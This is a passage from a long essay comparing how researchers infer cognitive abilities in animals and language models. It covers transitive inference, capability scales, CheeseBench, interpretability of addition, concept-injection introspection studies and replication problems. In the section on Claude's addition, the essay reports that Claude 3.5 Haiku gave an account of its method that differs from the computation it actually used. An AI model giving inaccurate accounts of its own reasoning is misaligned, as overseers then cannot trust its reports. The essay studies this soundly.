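| D against G, after joining two lists | D | D | G |

The first row is the standard test, which all three mechanisms pass. In the second row, the experimenter gives four times as many trials of D over E as of C over D. D is now correct on 80% of its trials, which raises its value to 0.93, well above B's. An animal that chooses by value should switch to D.

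Olga Lazareva and colleagues ran this kind of test on eight hooded crows in 2004, with rewards arranged to favour D. For four of the crows, the backs of the cards carried circles that shrank from A to E, and these crows chose B. The other four saw circles of equal size and chose B and D about equally often. Reward values can't explain the first group's choice. But the crows apparently needed a visible order to line the items up, so the experiment doesn't show that they could work out the order from the pairs alone.

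The third row separates picturing items along a line from reasoning step by step. An animal that pictures a line should confuse neighbours more often than items far apart, whereas one that reasons pair by pair should make more errors on wider gaps, because they take more steps. People, pigeons and macaques all find wider gaps easier, which psychologists call the *symbolic distance effect*. This counts against step-by-step reasoning but is only weak evidence against reward values, which would also produce a small effect in the same direction.

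For the last row, the animal learns a second list, F to J, and then a single new pair, E over F. If it joins the lists, it should choose D over G, because D comes earlier. If it chooses by reward value, it should choose G, which is second in its own list and has a value of 0.70 to D's 0.63. In 1996 Robert Treichler and Darlene Van Tilburg found that macaques chose as though they had joined the lists.

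The length of the list also matters. Allen (2006) points out that psychologists refined the associative accounts on the five-item task, and that it is unclear how well these accounts extend to primates that must rank scores of group members. In the model above, values level off so quickly that the tenth and twelfth items in a list of 20 would differ by less than a millionth, and an animal relying on them would be guessing. Other associative models may do better, but researchers should test them on long lists before assuming so.

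Members of one species may also use different mechanisms. Drake University's *relational learning* page reports that damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, impaired transitive choices only in pigeons that had not been relying on reward values. An average over all the pigeons would not have described either group accurately. The question of whether pigeons reason transitively may therefore have no single answer, even though each pigeon's choices can be explained.

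### The same test for GPT-4o

Rane and colleagues gave transitive inference tasks to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The version of their paper submitted for review reports these results:

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Short direct questions | 100% |
| Seven animals, listed from largest to smallest | 97% |
| Seven random strings of characters | 92% |
| Seven animals, with their true sizes reversed | 78% |
| Seven words, learned by trial and error | 40% |

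In the middle three tasks, the prompt stated how each item compared with the next, and the model had to compare items further apart in the order. If it had used only the stated relations, the items' names should not have affected its score. Its score fell when the prompt contradicted the animals' real sizes, which suggests that what it had learned about animals in training interfered. The model might still have been able to follow the relations despite these mistakes.

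The last task copied the animal experiment. GPT-4o chose between two unrelated words and found out in the next message whether it was correct. It had ten trials of each of the six neighbouring pairs and learned each pair within three to five. On new pairs that left out the words at the ends of the list, it did no better than chance. Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacked a general capacity for transitive inference.

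The pattern fits a model that had memorised six separate answers. Memorising that "lamp" beats "river" and "river" beats "coin" provides no stored answer for "lamp" against "coin". Reward values of the kind von Fersen proposed should have produced success, so the result is evidence against both that mechanism and an ordered list.

But GPT-4o could draw transitive inferences when someone stated the relation. It might have failed the last task because it never detected that the words had an order, not because it couldn't use one. Rane and colleagues could have tested this by telling it after training that the words were ranked. A higher score would have shown that its difficulty was in discovering the order. They also reported no human scores for the same messages, and people might miss a hidden ranking too. GPT-4o is now an old model, and these scores are weak evidence about its successors.

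The researchers also found a symbolic distance effect in the tasks with stated relations and compared it with the effect in people and animals. The resemblance may arise because pairs that are farther apart are more likely to include the first or last item. In a seven-item list, two of the five pairs that are two places apart include one of these items, but both pairs that are five places apart do. The first item is never the smaller one in the prompt, so a model can get any pair that includes it right without combining relations. To separate the effect of distance from this shortcut, researchers would have to compare only pairs from the middle of the list.

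The gaming problem applies to errors too, so an error that resembles a human one is weaker evidence in a language model than in a pigeon. Ying and colleagues distinguish *human-level* performance, which matches people's scores, from *human-like* performance, which also matches their mistakes and uncertainty. They note that a system could reach human-like judgements by a process quite unlike a person's.

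### Capacity minus demand

Signature testing usually compares a few mechanisms on a few tests. Statistical models can use hundreds of tasks, provided that someone has worked out what each demands. In the simplest form, the probability of success depends on how far the system's capacity exceeds the task's demand:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(capacity − demand))

A system with a capacity of 3 succeeds 88% of the time when the demand is 1, 50% when it is 3, and 12% when it is 5. If a task needs two capacities and neither can make up for the other, the model multiplies the two probabilities.

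Suppose two agents search for a reward that can be near or far and large or small. One agent has a navigation capacity of 4 and a visual capacity of 1, and the other has the reverse. The navigation demand is 3 for a far reward and 0 for a near one. The visual demand is 3 for a small reward and 0 for a large one.

| Reward | Good navigator | Good observer |
|---|---|---|
| Far and large | 53% | 12% |
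| Near and small | 12% | 53% |
| Far and small | 9% | 9% |
| Average | 25% | 25% |

The agents have the same average score and the same score for far, small rewards, so only their scores on the other two tasks show why each one fails. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) reverse this reasoning, using Bayes' theorem to find which capacities, biases and level of random error would best explain an agent's results.

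Burden and colleagues applied the method to the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition held in the *Animal-AI Environment*, a simulated arena for tests modelled on animal experiments, where agents had to find and reach rewards. They inferred the navigation ability, visual ability and any left or right preference of 68 competitors from their results on 69 simple tasks. They also held back a fifth of the tasks and predicted the agents' results on them. For agents that succeeded on 20% to 70% of tasks, these predictions were better than those based on the agent's average score. The results of agents that nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed had little variation to explain.

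Nobody knew the competitors' real capacities, so one team invented 30 agents and simulated their results on tests of *object permanence*, the understanding that objects continue to exist when out of sight. A second team, which did not know how the agents worked, described about three-quarters of them correctly. It did especially well on agents that had object permanence but failed because of a single weakness, such as poor navigation.

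The second team missed the "fraudsters", agents that used tricks such as going to the place where they had last seen the reward. It also misjudged an agent that had object permanence only in tests with cups. Every other object permanence test used platforms, so the model attributed part of the failure to difficulty with platforms. A statistical model can identify only the explanations its designers include. The results also can't distinguish two mechanisms that predict the same result on every task in the set.

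In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues reported that children aged 6 to 10 and competition agents did about equally well at basic navigation in the same arena, but the agents did worse on detours and hidden objects. These agents had learned by trial and error in simulations and had no language. In 2024 Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues tested multimodal language models in the arena. The models, which have since been superseded, completed some tasks but did worse than children.

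### Scales for language models

Burden and colleagues' method needs an expert to analyse every task. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o instead to analyse 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated each question from 0 to 5 or above on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the question was. Its ratings correlated well with those agreed by five people (0.86 on average).

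A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success, counting only questions that place no higher demand on any other scale. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the relevant questions right. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would push that score below 40%, but the ability, which is supposed to describe the model rather than the mix of questions, would stay at 4.3.

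To test the scales, Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to predict whether each of 15 language models would answer a question correctly. They compared these predictions with those from a language model trained on the question text and from a simpler numerical summary of the question's words. The table gives the chance that a predictor rates a question the tested model gets right above one it gets wrong. Guessing would score 0.50.

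| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Summary of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The advantage of the demand ratings grows as the questions become less familiar, as we should expect if the ratings capture something general. They are still far from perfect. On new benchmarks, the figure was 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail.

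Microsoft, one of the institutions behind the work, claims in its account *ADeLe* that the predictor is about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 paper, 0.88 is the predictor's score for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and it measures how well the predictor ranks questions, not the percentage of its predictions that are right.

Accurately predicting a model's success doesn't identify the mechanism behind it. A model with a high score for "mind modelling" can answer harder questions about what people think, but we can't tell from the score whether the model represents beliefs. That scale was also based on only about 300 questions. The demand levels reflect what people find hard, so they can miss obstacles specific to language models, such as the way numbers are split into tokens, which makes some sums difficult.

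### Whether a test measures what its name promises

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the capacity it is meant to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who introduced the term to psychology in 1955, argued that no single result establishes it. Researchers have to derive many predictions about scores from a theory of the capacity and check them. For example, scores on a test of logical reasoning should fall as the logic gets harder, stay about the same when only the vocabulary changes, and agree with scores on other tests of logic.

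Zhou and colleagues check part of this without testing any model. A benchmark is *sensitive* if its questions cover a wide range of demand for the intended capacity, and *specific* if they demand little else. The Civil Service Examination questions in one benchmark are supposed to measure logical reasoning but also demand a good deal of several other abilities, so a low score could have many causes. TimeQA and two other tests of reasoning about time lack sensitivity instead, covering such a narrow range of difficulty that models with very different abilities could get similar scores.

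These are faults in the questions. A benchmark whose questions make the right demands can still have a doubtful answer key, as with the tests of social judgement that Ying and colleagues checked.

### Language models in rodent mazes

A test can also lose its validity when someone adapts it for a new kind of subject. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turned nine rodent experiments into small maps made of text characters. A language model moves through them, receives rewards or penalties, and has to discover the goal. It gets general advice on strategy but no instructions for the specific task, and it can keep notes of up to 500 characters.

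| | Average success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |
| Rodents (approximate) | 78.9% |
| Best open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.0% |
| Random moves | 38.0% |

Bugaud concludes that the best models match or exceed rodents on these tasks, but he did not test any rodents on them. He estimated the rodent scores from published learning curves, after converting measures such as path length into passes and failures. For one task he used data from rats that had been exercising, which avoided a shock about 70% of the time, while sedentary rats avoided it about 53% of the time. The rodents had also trained over several sessions.

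The models' averages use the best result from three ways of displaying each maze. Using only the overhead map lowers scores by about 5 to 15 points. For Opus 4.7, that would mean a score between 72% and 82%, which might or might not be above the rodent figure. One model's score ranged from 20% to 57% with other changes to the interface, such as how many moves the model had to plan at once. Bugaud accepts that the results describe a model together with its interface.

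The pattern of scores across tasks is more informative about mechanism than the average. In the radial arm maze, the subject has to collect food from four of eight arms without going back to one it has emptied. Rodents succeeded about 70% of the time, the best open-weight model 10%, and Opus 4.7 100%. In the shuttle box, the subject has to change compartments when a signal warns of a shock. Most of the leading commercial models scored 10% to 40%, while a simple program that learned from rewards scored 100%. A rat and a language model with similar averages may therefore be succeeding at different tasks, and probably in different ways.

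Success in the radial maze may not require the same capacity in rats and models. A rat has to remember which arms it has visited, but a model can write them down. As with the harness for ARC-AGI-3, the notes may do part of the task for the model. Testing models with and without notes would show how much the notes help.

CheeseBench's text version of the Morris water maze has a more serious problem, because a model can pass it without learning a location. In the original task, a rat swims in cloudy water until it finds a platform hidden below the surface, and over several trials it learns the platform's location from landmarks around the pool. CheeseBench marks the platform on the map with a symbol, and a program that found the symbol and took the shortest route succeeded every time. Researchers who use real water mazes often remove the platform after training and record where the rat searches.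 A rat that has learned the location keeps swimming around the empty spot. Removing the symbol from the text version would test models the same way, because a model that had only been following the symbol would have nothing to guide it to the spot.

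## Evidence from inside brains and models

Researchers don't always see how to change a test to tell two mechanisms apart, so they also look inside the system. They record from neurons or read a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it runs. This can show that a system succeeded by using a shortcut, or that it has a capacity that didn't appear in its behavior.

A signal can track a quantity without affecting the system's behaviour. The needle of a fuel gauge tracks the petrol in the tank, but pushing it to "full" won't take the car any further. To learn whether a system uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and check whether the behaviour changes too.

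### Neurons that respond to number

Andreas Nieder's group trained monkeys to look at dots, remember how many there were, and respond if the next display had the same number. *Magnitude Codes for Cross-Modal Working Memory in the Primate Frontal Association Cortex* describes a neuron in the prefrontal cortex that responded most strongly to six, out of numbers from 1 to 30. Other neurons there responded to number whether the monkey had seen dots or heard pulses of sound, so the size or brightness of the dots can't explain their activity.

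A neuron that responds most strongly to six also responds to five and seven, and neurons tuned to larger numbers respond to a wider range. According to *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence*, the animals' mistakes follow the same pattern. They confuse close numbers more than distant ones, and large numbers more than small ones. Crows have similar neurons, although bird and primate forebrains have evolved separately for over 320 million years, according to *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity*.

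This match between neurons and mistakes is good evidence that monkeys and crows represent approximate number. It doesn't show that they count, which requires exact numbers, or that they use these neurons to choose. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* reports that when researchers inactivated either of two areas in the parietal cortex, monkeys became worse at judging both number and colour, so the areas may support attention or decisions in general. An earlier study suggested that number neurons there matter for behaviour, but inactivating a whole area also silences neurons that do other things. A more precise experiment would activate the neurons that respond most to six while a monkey is remembering four dots, then test whether it looks for six.

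### A network that adds around a clock

Researchers can make such precise changes in an artificial network. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues did so with one of the small clock-addition networks in which memorised answers interfere with a general method. Its addition wrapped around at 113 instead of 12, and they trained it on about 30% of the possible sums. It soon got those right, but got the rest right only much later in training.

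The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network added angles using sines and cosines, with identities such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* · cos *y* − sin *x* · sin *y*

For the sum *a* + *b*, it gave each possible answer *c* a score made up of terms of the form

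cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. With a single value of *k*, some wrong answer would always score 0.998. The network used five values of *k*, and an answer that scores well on all five is almost certainly right.

Nanda and colleagues then removed everything from the network except these five components. The reduced network began to improve well before the full network got better at new sums, so the general method was already forming while the memorised answers were masking it. When the researchers instead removed only the five components, the network still got its training sums right early in training, but later did worse on them because it had come to rely on the general method. The full network's score on new sums rose sharply only after further training had removed the memorised answers.

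### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

In March 2025 Anthropic researchers described how a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, works out 36 + 59. One route through the model estimates that the sum is around 92. Another works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The model combines the two to get 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

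Claude described a correct way to add, but not the one it used. Beger and colleagues tested the ConceptARC rules by checking that a stated method produces the model's answer. That check would not have revealed the mismatch here, because the school method Claude described also gives 95.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) investigated which internal states a model can put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they found a pattern of activations that, on average across a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", they found the pattern for "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.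 Similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 questions.

This is strong evidence that the model first identifies the animal the question refers to and then uses it to find the number of legs. We would not expect a model that had memorised the whole sentence to answer 6. The spider pattern is unlikely to have contained a trace of the number 8, because swapping the animal took effect at an earlier stage of processing than swapping the answer.

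Models also use information that doesn't take this reportable form. Claude can continue a text with lines of even width, which requires tracking the number of characters in each line. Gurnee and colleagues found no number words among the patterns while Claude did this. When they asked for the line's length, number words appeared and Claude answered 46. Replacing the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties changed its answer to 65 but didn't affect where it broke lines. The two routes in Haiku's addition may be similarly hard for it to report, though Gurnee and colleagues studied newer models.

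### Asking a model about an injected thought

A model that misdescribes its arithmetic might still be able to report some of its internal states. Its reports alone are poor evidence of this because of the gaming problem, so Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, put a known state into Claude and asked about it, a method called *concept injection*.

To find a pattern for bread, for example, he recorded Claude's activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He told Claude that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected anything. To succeed, Claude had to name the concept and report the injection before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't work out the answer from its own reply.

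Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. It often failed to detect weak injections, and very strong ones made it produce nonsense. In one trial where the injected concept was "ocean", Claude responded that it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm.

An injection might simply make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same patterns while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no, and it did not say yes more often. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) report in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that injections pushed a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, towards yes just as much on questions like "Can humans breathe underwater?" as on questions about the injection. But *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), by the same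 group, found that this model could tell which of ten sentences an injection had altered far more often than chance, a task where a tendency to say yes would not help.

Detecting an injection is also easier than naming it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Among coherent replies, Qwen3-235B detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 14% of the time. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". It seems to have detected something unusual and then guessed what it was. In 29% of trials at one setting, injections also led it to claim that it felt as though it had hands.

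In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) questioned whether models detect injections specifically. In some trials, instead of injecting a concept, they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought anyway, and could not reliably tell the two cases apart even when given both as answer options. Their reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to anything odd. Lindsey had found that Claude models could distinguish an injected concept from a sentence they were reading, but an ordinary sentence is much less odd than a statement that the model is obsessed with something.

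Other researchers think the usual test underestimates models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of Google's Gemma 3 27B.

| Version of the model | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports one when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Before training as an assistant | about 40% | 42% |
| After that training | 11% | 0% |
| After that training, with refusals suppressed | 64% | 7% |

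The first version says yes about equally often with and without an injection, so its reports are uninformative. The second version is reliable when it says yes but misses most injections. Macar and colleagues made the third version by removing a pattern of activations linked to refusing requests. If half the trials contain an injection, 90% of this version's yes answers are correct. Macar and colleagues suspect that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts, which would make its usual failure to report injections a poor guide to what it can detect.

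In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues intervened on the parts of smaller models that produce such reports. The models had to identify which of ten positions in a text had received an injection, or answer "none". When the researchers reset 32 attention heads, components that carry information between positions, the models answered "none" more often even though the injection was still there. When they redirected one or two later heads to another position, that position became the most common answer.

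Singh and colleagues reserve "introspection" in its strong sense for cases in which one internal state represents another. A simple alarm that goes off when activations grow too large could pass many of these tests without any such representation. Zou and colleagues count noticing an internal change as introspection, provided the report depends on the change and doesn't merely put it into words. The two groups could agree about the result of every experiment and still disagree about what counts as introspection. Under either definition, a model's ability to notice a strong artificial disturbance is little reason to trust its account of how it adds numbers.

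### Whether an unfamiliar method counts

Millière and Rathkopf object to mechanistic chauvinism, which would include deciding from Haiku's two routes that it can't really add. In their view, competence depends on how widely a method works. A general procedure for addition counts as competence, whether or not people use it, but a table of memorised sums doesn't, because it can't answer a new sum. By this standard, Nanda's network could add around its clock, because it solved sums that were not in its training.

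To the objection that human thought is the only standard we have, especially for models that learned from human writing, they reply that research has to start from human abilities, but they don't think a system must match a human ability in every respect to count as having it. If the definition of an ability included the material that carries it out, no computer could have it, and experiments would be pointless. Few people would deny that a crow can judge number just because it lacks a monkey's layered cortex.

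A better sceptical argument is that different methods may give the same answers on a test and different ones elsewhere. The school method, for instance, works for numbers of any length, but Haiku's depends on the accuracy of its estimate. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so the estimate must be less than 5 away from the true sum to pick out the right one. That allows an error of about 5% for a sum near 95 but only about 0.005% for a sum near 95,000, where the model would need a far better estimate or additional routes.

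People and the model use different methods, which is a reason to test both on longer sums and to judge from the results how far the model's competence extends.

### Errors made by the tools

Tools for looking inside a system can lead to over-attribution. One common tool is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed a model's processing of one of nine sentences and trained a probe to identify which one. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. Even before any training, when the model's connections were random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, against about 11% for guessing. The probe could read a trace of the disturbance that the model had not yet learned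 to use.

Number neurons raise the same problem, because tuning to number can evidently arise without any learning about number. In 2021 Gwangsu Kim and colleagues found units tuned to number in an untrained image-recognition network. A match between the units' activity and behaviour is more persuasive evidence that an animal or network uses them to judge number, and the effects of intervening on the units are the most persuasive.

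The tools can also miss things a model is doing. Someone who searched for number words while Claude was breaking lines would have found none and might have concluded that it wasn't keeping count. Gurnee and colleagues' method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Anthropic's researchers traced Haiku's addition by replacing parts of the model with a more readable substitute, which may not work quite the same way as the original. They said their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

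Interventions have their own weaknesses. A large artificial change can push a model into a state it would never reach on its own, and the result may depend on where researchers make the change. When Rubin and colleagues disturbed the fully trained model at its first layer, it identified the right sentence 89.6% of the time, compared with 37.7% when they disturbed it six layers later. Outside researchers also can't run these experiments on models whose activations are private. Singh and colleagues had to use open models instead of Claude, so they couldn't test whether Claude would mistake an odd prompt for an injected thought.

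## What replications show about claims for animals, plants and cells

A well-designed experiment can still produce a wrong result by chance. If journals mostly publish positive results, readers will overestimate what animals can do even if every author is careful. Researchers check for this by analysing many published studies together, or by repeating one experiment in many laboratories.

### How much published results exaggerate

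A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies to estimate an average effect. Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues (2025), in *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings*, examined 28 papers containing meta-analyses of learning, memory and decision-making in animals. The papers contained 48 estimates of an average effect, based on 5,740 studies.

*Publication bias* arises when researchers and journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones. Small studies then tend to report larger effects than big ones, and early studies larger effects than later ones. Mizuno and colleagues used these patterns to estimate what each average effect would have been without the bias. Of the 31 average effects that were statistically significant before the correction, 18 were not significant after it.

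They then calculated three measures, taking each average as the true effect:

- *Power* is the probability that a study will get a significant result if the effect is real and as large as assumed.
- *Type M error* (M for magnitude) is how many times too large significant results are on average.
- *Type S error* (S for sign) is the probability that a significant result points in the wrong direction.

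| | Single studies, before correction | Single studies, after | Meta-analyses, before correction | Meta-analyses, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 17% | 9% | 82% | 45% |
| Exaggeration (Type M) | 2.9 times | 7.8 times | 1.1 times | 2.0 times |
| Wrong direction (Type S) | 3% | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |

The paper's abstract describes 82% and 45% as effect sizes, but its results show that they are the statistical power of the meta-analyses. The paper also gives a second average for the 82% figure, 114%, which is impossible because power is a probability. The paper is a preprint that has not gone through peer review, and its numbers are best treated as approximate.

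Studies with low power tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. Suppose that birds raised in interesting cages solve 3 more puzzles in every 100 than birds raised in bare ones, and that a small study measures this difference with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 5 puzzles. A result is significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 9.8 puzzles. The study's power, its chance of getting a significant result, is about 9%. Any significant estimate will be at least three times the size of the true difference, and the average one will be four times its size. About one significant result in 18 will wrongly show that birds from bare cages solve more puzzles. The exaggeration grows quickly as the true effect gets smaller, which helps explain why the average in the table is even higher.

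Low power also produces both kinds of error about animal minds. If researchers test 1,000 claims, 300 of them true, with 9% power and the usual 5% false-alarm rate, they will get significant results for 27 true claims and 35 false ones, and will miss the other 273 true claims. If journals publish only the significant results, more than half of the published claims will be false. If researchers instead treat every non-significant result as proof that the effect is absent, they will be wrong 273 times out of 938. In the terms of the opening example, a significant result raises the probability that a claim is true from 0.30 to only 0.44, and a non-significant one lowers it to 0.29.

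The 9% figure should not be applied to every question about animal minds. Many of the meta-analyses cover factors that may affect how well animals learn, such as a fatty diet in rats, lost sleep, or pesticides in bees. A rat that learns a maze more slowly on a fatty diet can still learn it, and the diet's effect may be far smaller than the difference between having an ability and lacking it.

The correction for publication bias may also be too large. Small studies sometimes find larger effects for reasons other than publication bias, such as a stronger treatment or more careful measurement. An average that is no longer significant after the correction may still reflect a real effect.

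### Claims of success and claims of absence

*Trialling Meta-Research in Comparative Cognition* (Farrar, Altschul and colleagues, 2020) is more directly about abilities. It surveys 116 experiments from 63 papers on physical cognition, or how animals deal with objects, for example when they choose a tool or pull a string. The median experiment tested seven animals.

Between 44% and 59% of the papers claimed that the animals had an ability or had passed a test, depending on how strictly the survey defined such a claim. Between 10% and 17% made negative claims, and the rest were inconclusive. By contrast, an earlier study found that just over 90% of papers testing a hypothesis in psychology and psychiatry reported support for it.

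The surveyed papers still showed signs of publication bias. A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. In the survey, the number of p-values dropped noticeably just above 0.05. Some results that narrowly missed significance may have gone unpublished, or researchers may have adjusted their analyses until the p-values fell below 0.05. None of the 15 papers on crows and their relatives made a negative claim, while papers on parrots made as many negative claims as positive ones under the survey's original definitions. This difference might reflect the birds' abilities or a reluctance to publish failures by crows.

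A study of only a few animals doesn't always have low statistical power, because each animal can do many trials. Daniel Povinelli gave chimpanzees a tube with a trap in it, so that pushing the food the wrong way dropped it into a hole. One chimpanzee, Megan, was right on 80 of 100 trials, which almost never happens by guessing. None of the others did significantly better than chance, so a group average would have hidden her success. Across the survey, the results for individual animals looked like those of research with fairly high power, while the evidence from group averages was weaker. However, Megan's score is strong evidence only about Megan, and another laboratory could test seven different chimpanzees and find that none of them can avoid the trap.

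Some claims that an animal lacks an ability rest on a non-significant result, which does not by itself show that there is no effect. Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, collected 283 articles on animal cognition, behaviour and welfare that made a negative statement based on a non-significant result. Of the 44 titles that mentioned such a result, 84% presented it as showing no effect, as did 63% of the statements in abstracts and 41% of those in results sections. For example, one title stated that marmosets evaluate how people treat each other but Japanese monkeys do not.

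Abstracts often stated findings more strongly than the results sections did. In 67 of the 119 cases where the results section correctly called a result non-significant, the abstract said that there was no effect. Some authors may use "no difference" as shorthand for "no significant difference", and nobody has measured how readers understand it. The survey included only articles that contained negative statements, so it can't show how common such statements are in the field.

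An *equivalence test* is a better way to support a claim of absence. The researcher chooses in advance the smallest difference that would matter, then tests whether the data rule out a difference that large. The study of birds and puzzles would fail such a test. Even if it found no difference between the two groups, its results would be compatible with a true difference of nearly 10 puzzles in either direction.

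The published record therefore does not lean in one direction. Significant effects tend to be too large, and denials tend to be too confident.

### Samples from a single site

Testing more animals reduces chance error, but not the error that comes from taking them all from the same place. Animals at one zoo share a diet, keepers and a history of earlier experiments, and any of these can affect their scores. Squirrel monkeys, for instance, did far worse on the transparent cylinder test at one site than at another.

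Farrar and colleagues simulated how differences between sites affect comparisons between species. They invented 100 sites with chimpanzees and 100 with bonobos, and gave the two species the same average self-control. Sites differed from one another about as much as individuals at the same site did. They then compared 10 chimpanzees from one site with 10 bonobos from another, and repeated this 100,000 times. They found a statistically significant difference between the species in 49% of the comparisons, where a researcher using the usual threshold would expect 5%.

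Testing more animals at each site would make this worse. Under the same assumptions, comparing 100 animals of each species would produce a false species difference about 83% of the time. The two sites differ, and a larger sample is more likely to detect that difference, which the researcher then mistakes for one between species. The remedy is to test animals at more sites.

### The same experiment in many laboratories

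Large joint projects similar to the infant study by 37 laboratories have begun to do this with animals. One of them tested dogs' ability to follow human pointing, which many earlier experiments had reported. Researchers disagree about whether dogs take the gesture as a message or have learned that food tends to turn up near human hands.

In *ManyDogs 1* (Espinosa and colleagues, 2023), the ManyDogs Project tested dogs at 20 sites in eight countries to see whether they treat pointing as a message. An experimenter knelt, hid food under one of two cups, and pointed to that cup for two seconds with the arm across the body. In one condition, the experimenter looked at the dog and said its name and "look!" In the other, the experimenter looked at the floor and cleared their throat. If dogs treat pointing as a message, they should follow it more often when someone is obviously addressing them.

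The 455 dogs in the analysis chose the right cup 53% of the time when the experimenter addressed them and 52% when the experimenter did not. Guessing would give 50%. A dog that followed the pointing on 6% of trials and guessed on the rest would score 53%.

Espinosa, Hare and colleagues (2024) explain in *Data from ManyDogs 1* that equal scores with and without eye contact and speech would suggest that dogs follow pointing indiscriminately, perhaps because they associate it with food. But these dogs hardly followed it, so eye contact and speech could make little difference. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for either explanation.

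The result is also weak evidence that dogs can't follow pointing. Earlier experiments had already suggested that dogs have trouble with some cross-body gestures, and *Replicability in canine behavioral science*, a set of slides about the project, says that the choice of method probably explains the low scores. The result does challenge the general claim that dogs follow human pointing, since they evidently follow some kinds much better than others.

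In a pilot experiment in Vienna, 61 dogs were right 60% of the time when the experimenter addressed them and 53% when the experimenter did not, a significant difference. If one laboratory had worked alone, it could have published this result as evidence that dogs understand pointing as communication. The much larger study suggests that the pilot overestimated the difference, although dogs in Vienna may also differ from dogs elsewhere.

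The project had flaws of its own. It tested 704 dogs, but 235 did not finish. Mizuno and colleagues warn that leaving out such animals can inflate estimates of ability, because the ones that drop out may be those doing badly. At eight sites, some of the people holding the dogs could see where the food was. Dogs did no better at these sites than at the others, so there is no sign that their handlers helped them the way questioners had helped Clever Hans.

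ManyPrimates, a similar project for monkeys, apes and lemurs, began with short-term memory. *Establishing an infrastructure for collaboration in primate cognition research* (Altschul, Beran and colleagues, 2019) describes the first study, of 176 animals from 12 species at 11 sites. An experimenter hid food under one of three cups and waited 0, 15 or 30 seconds before the animal chose. The animals did better after shorter delays, as earlier research had predicted. The project later reported the same pattern among 421 animals from 41 species in *The evolution of primate short-term memory* (2022). Closely related species also had similar scores, and apes did better overall than the monkeys of Africa and Asia.

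These results are far more reliable than any single laboratory's, but it is less clear what they measure, because repeating a test in many places does not improve its construct validity. *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* points out that if the test measured only memory, all species should have done equally well with no delay, and they did not. Species with larger brains scored higher, but as the delay grew, their scores fell just as steeply as those of other species. The larger-brained species may pay closer attention when someone hides food, rather than remember where it is for longer.

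Different memory tests can also give different results for the same species. *Common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus) excel in a one-trial spatial memory test, yet perform poorly in a classical memory task* reports one such case. It also cites research in which chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans got worse at finding food as the delay grew from two minutes to four hours, but did better after a delay of 24 hours. Some of the apes that failed after four hours must therefore have kept the memory but been temporarily unable to use it.

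### Associative learning in pea plants

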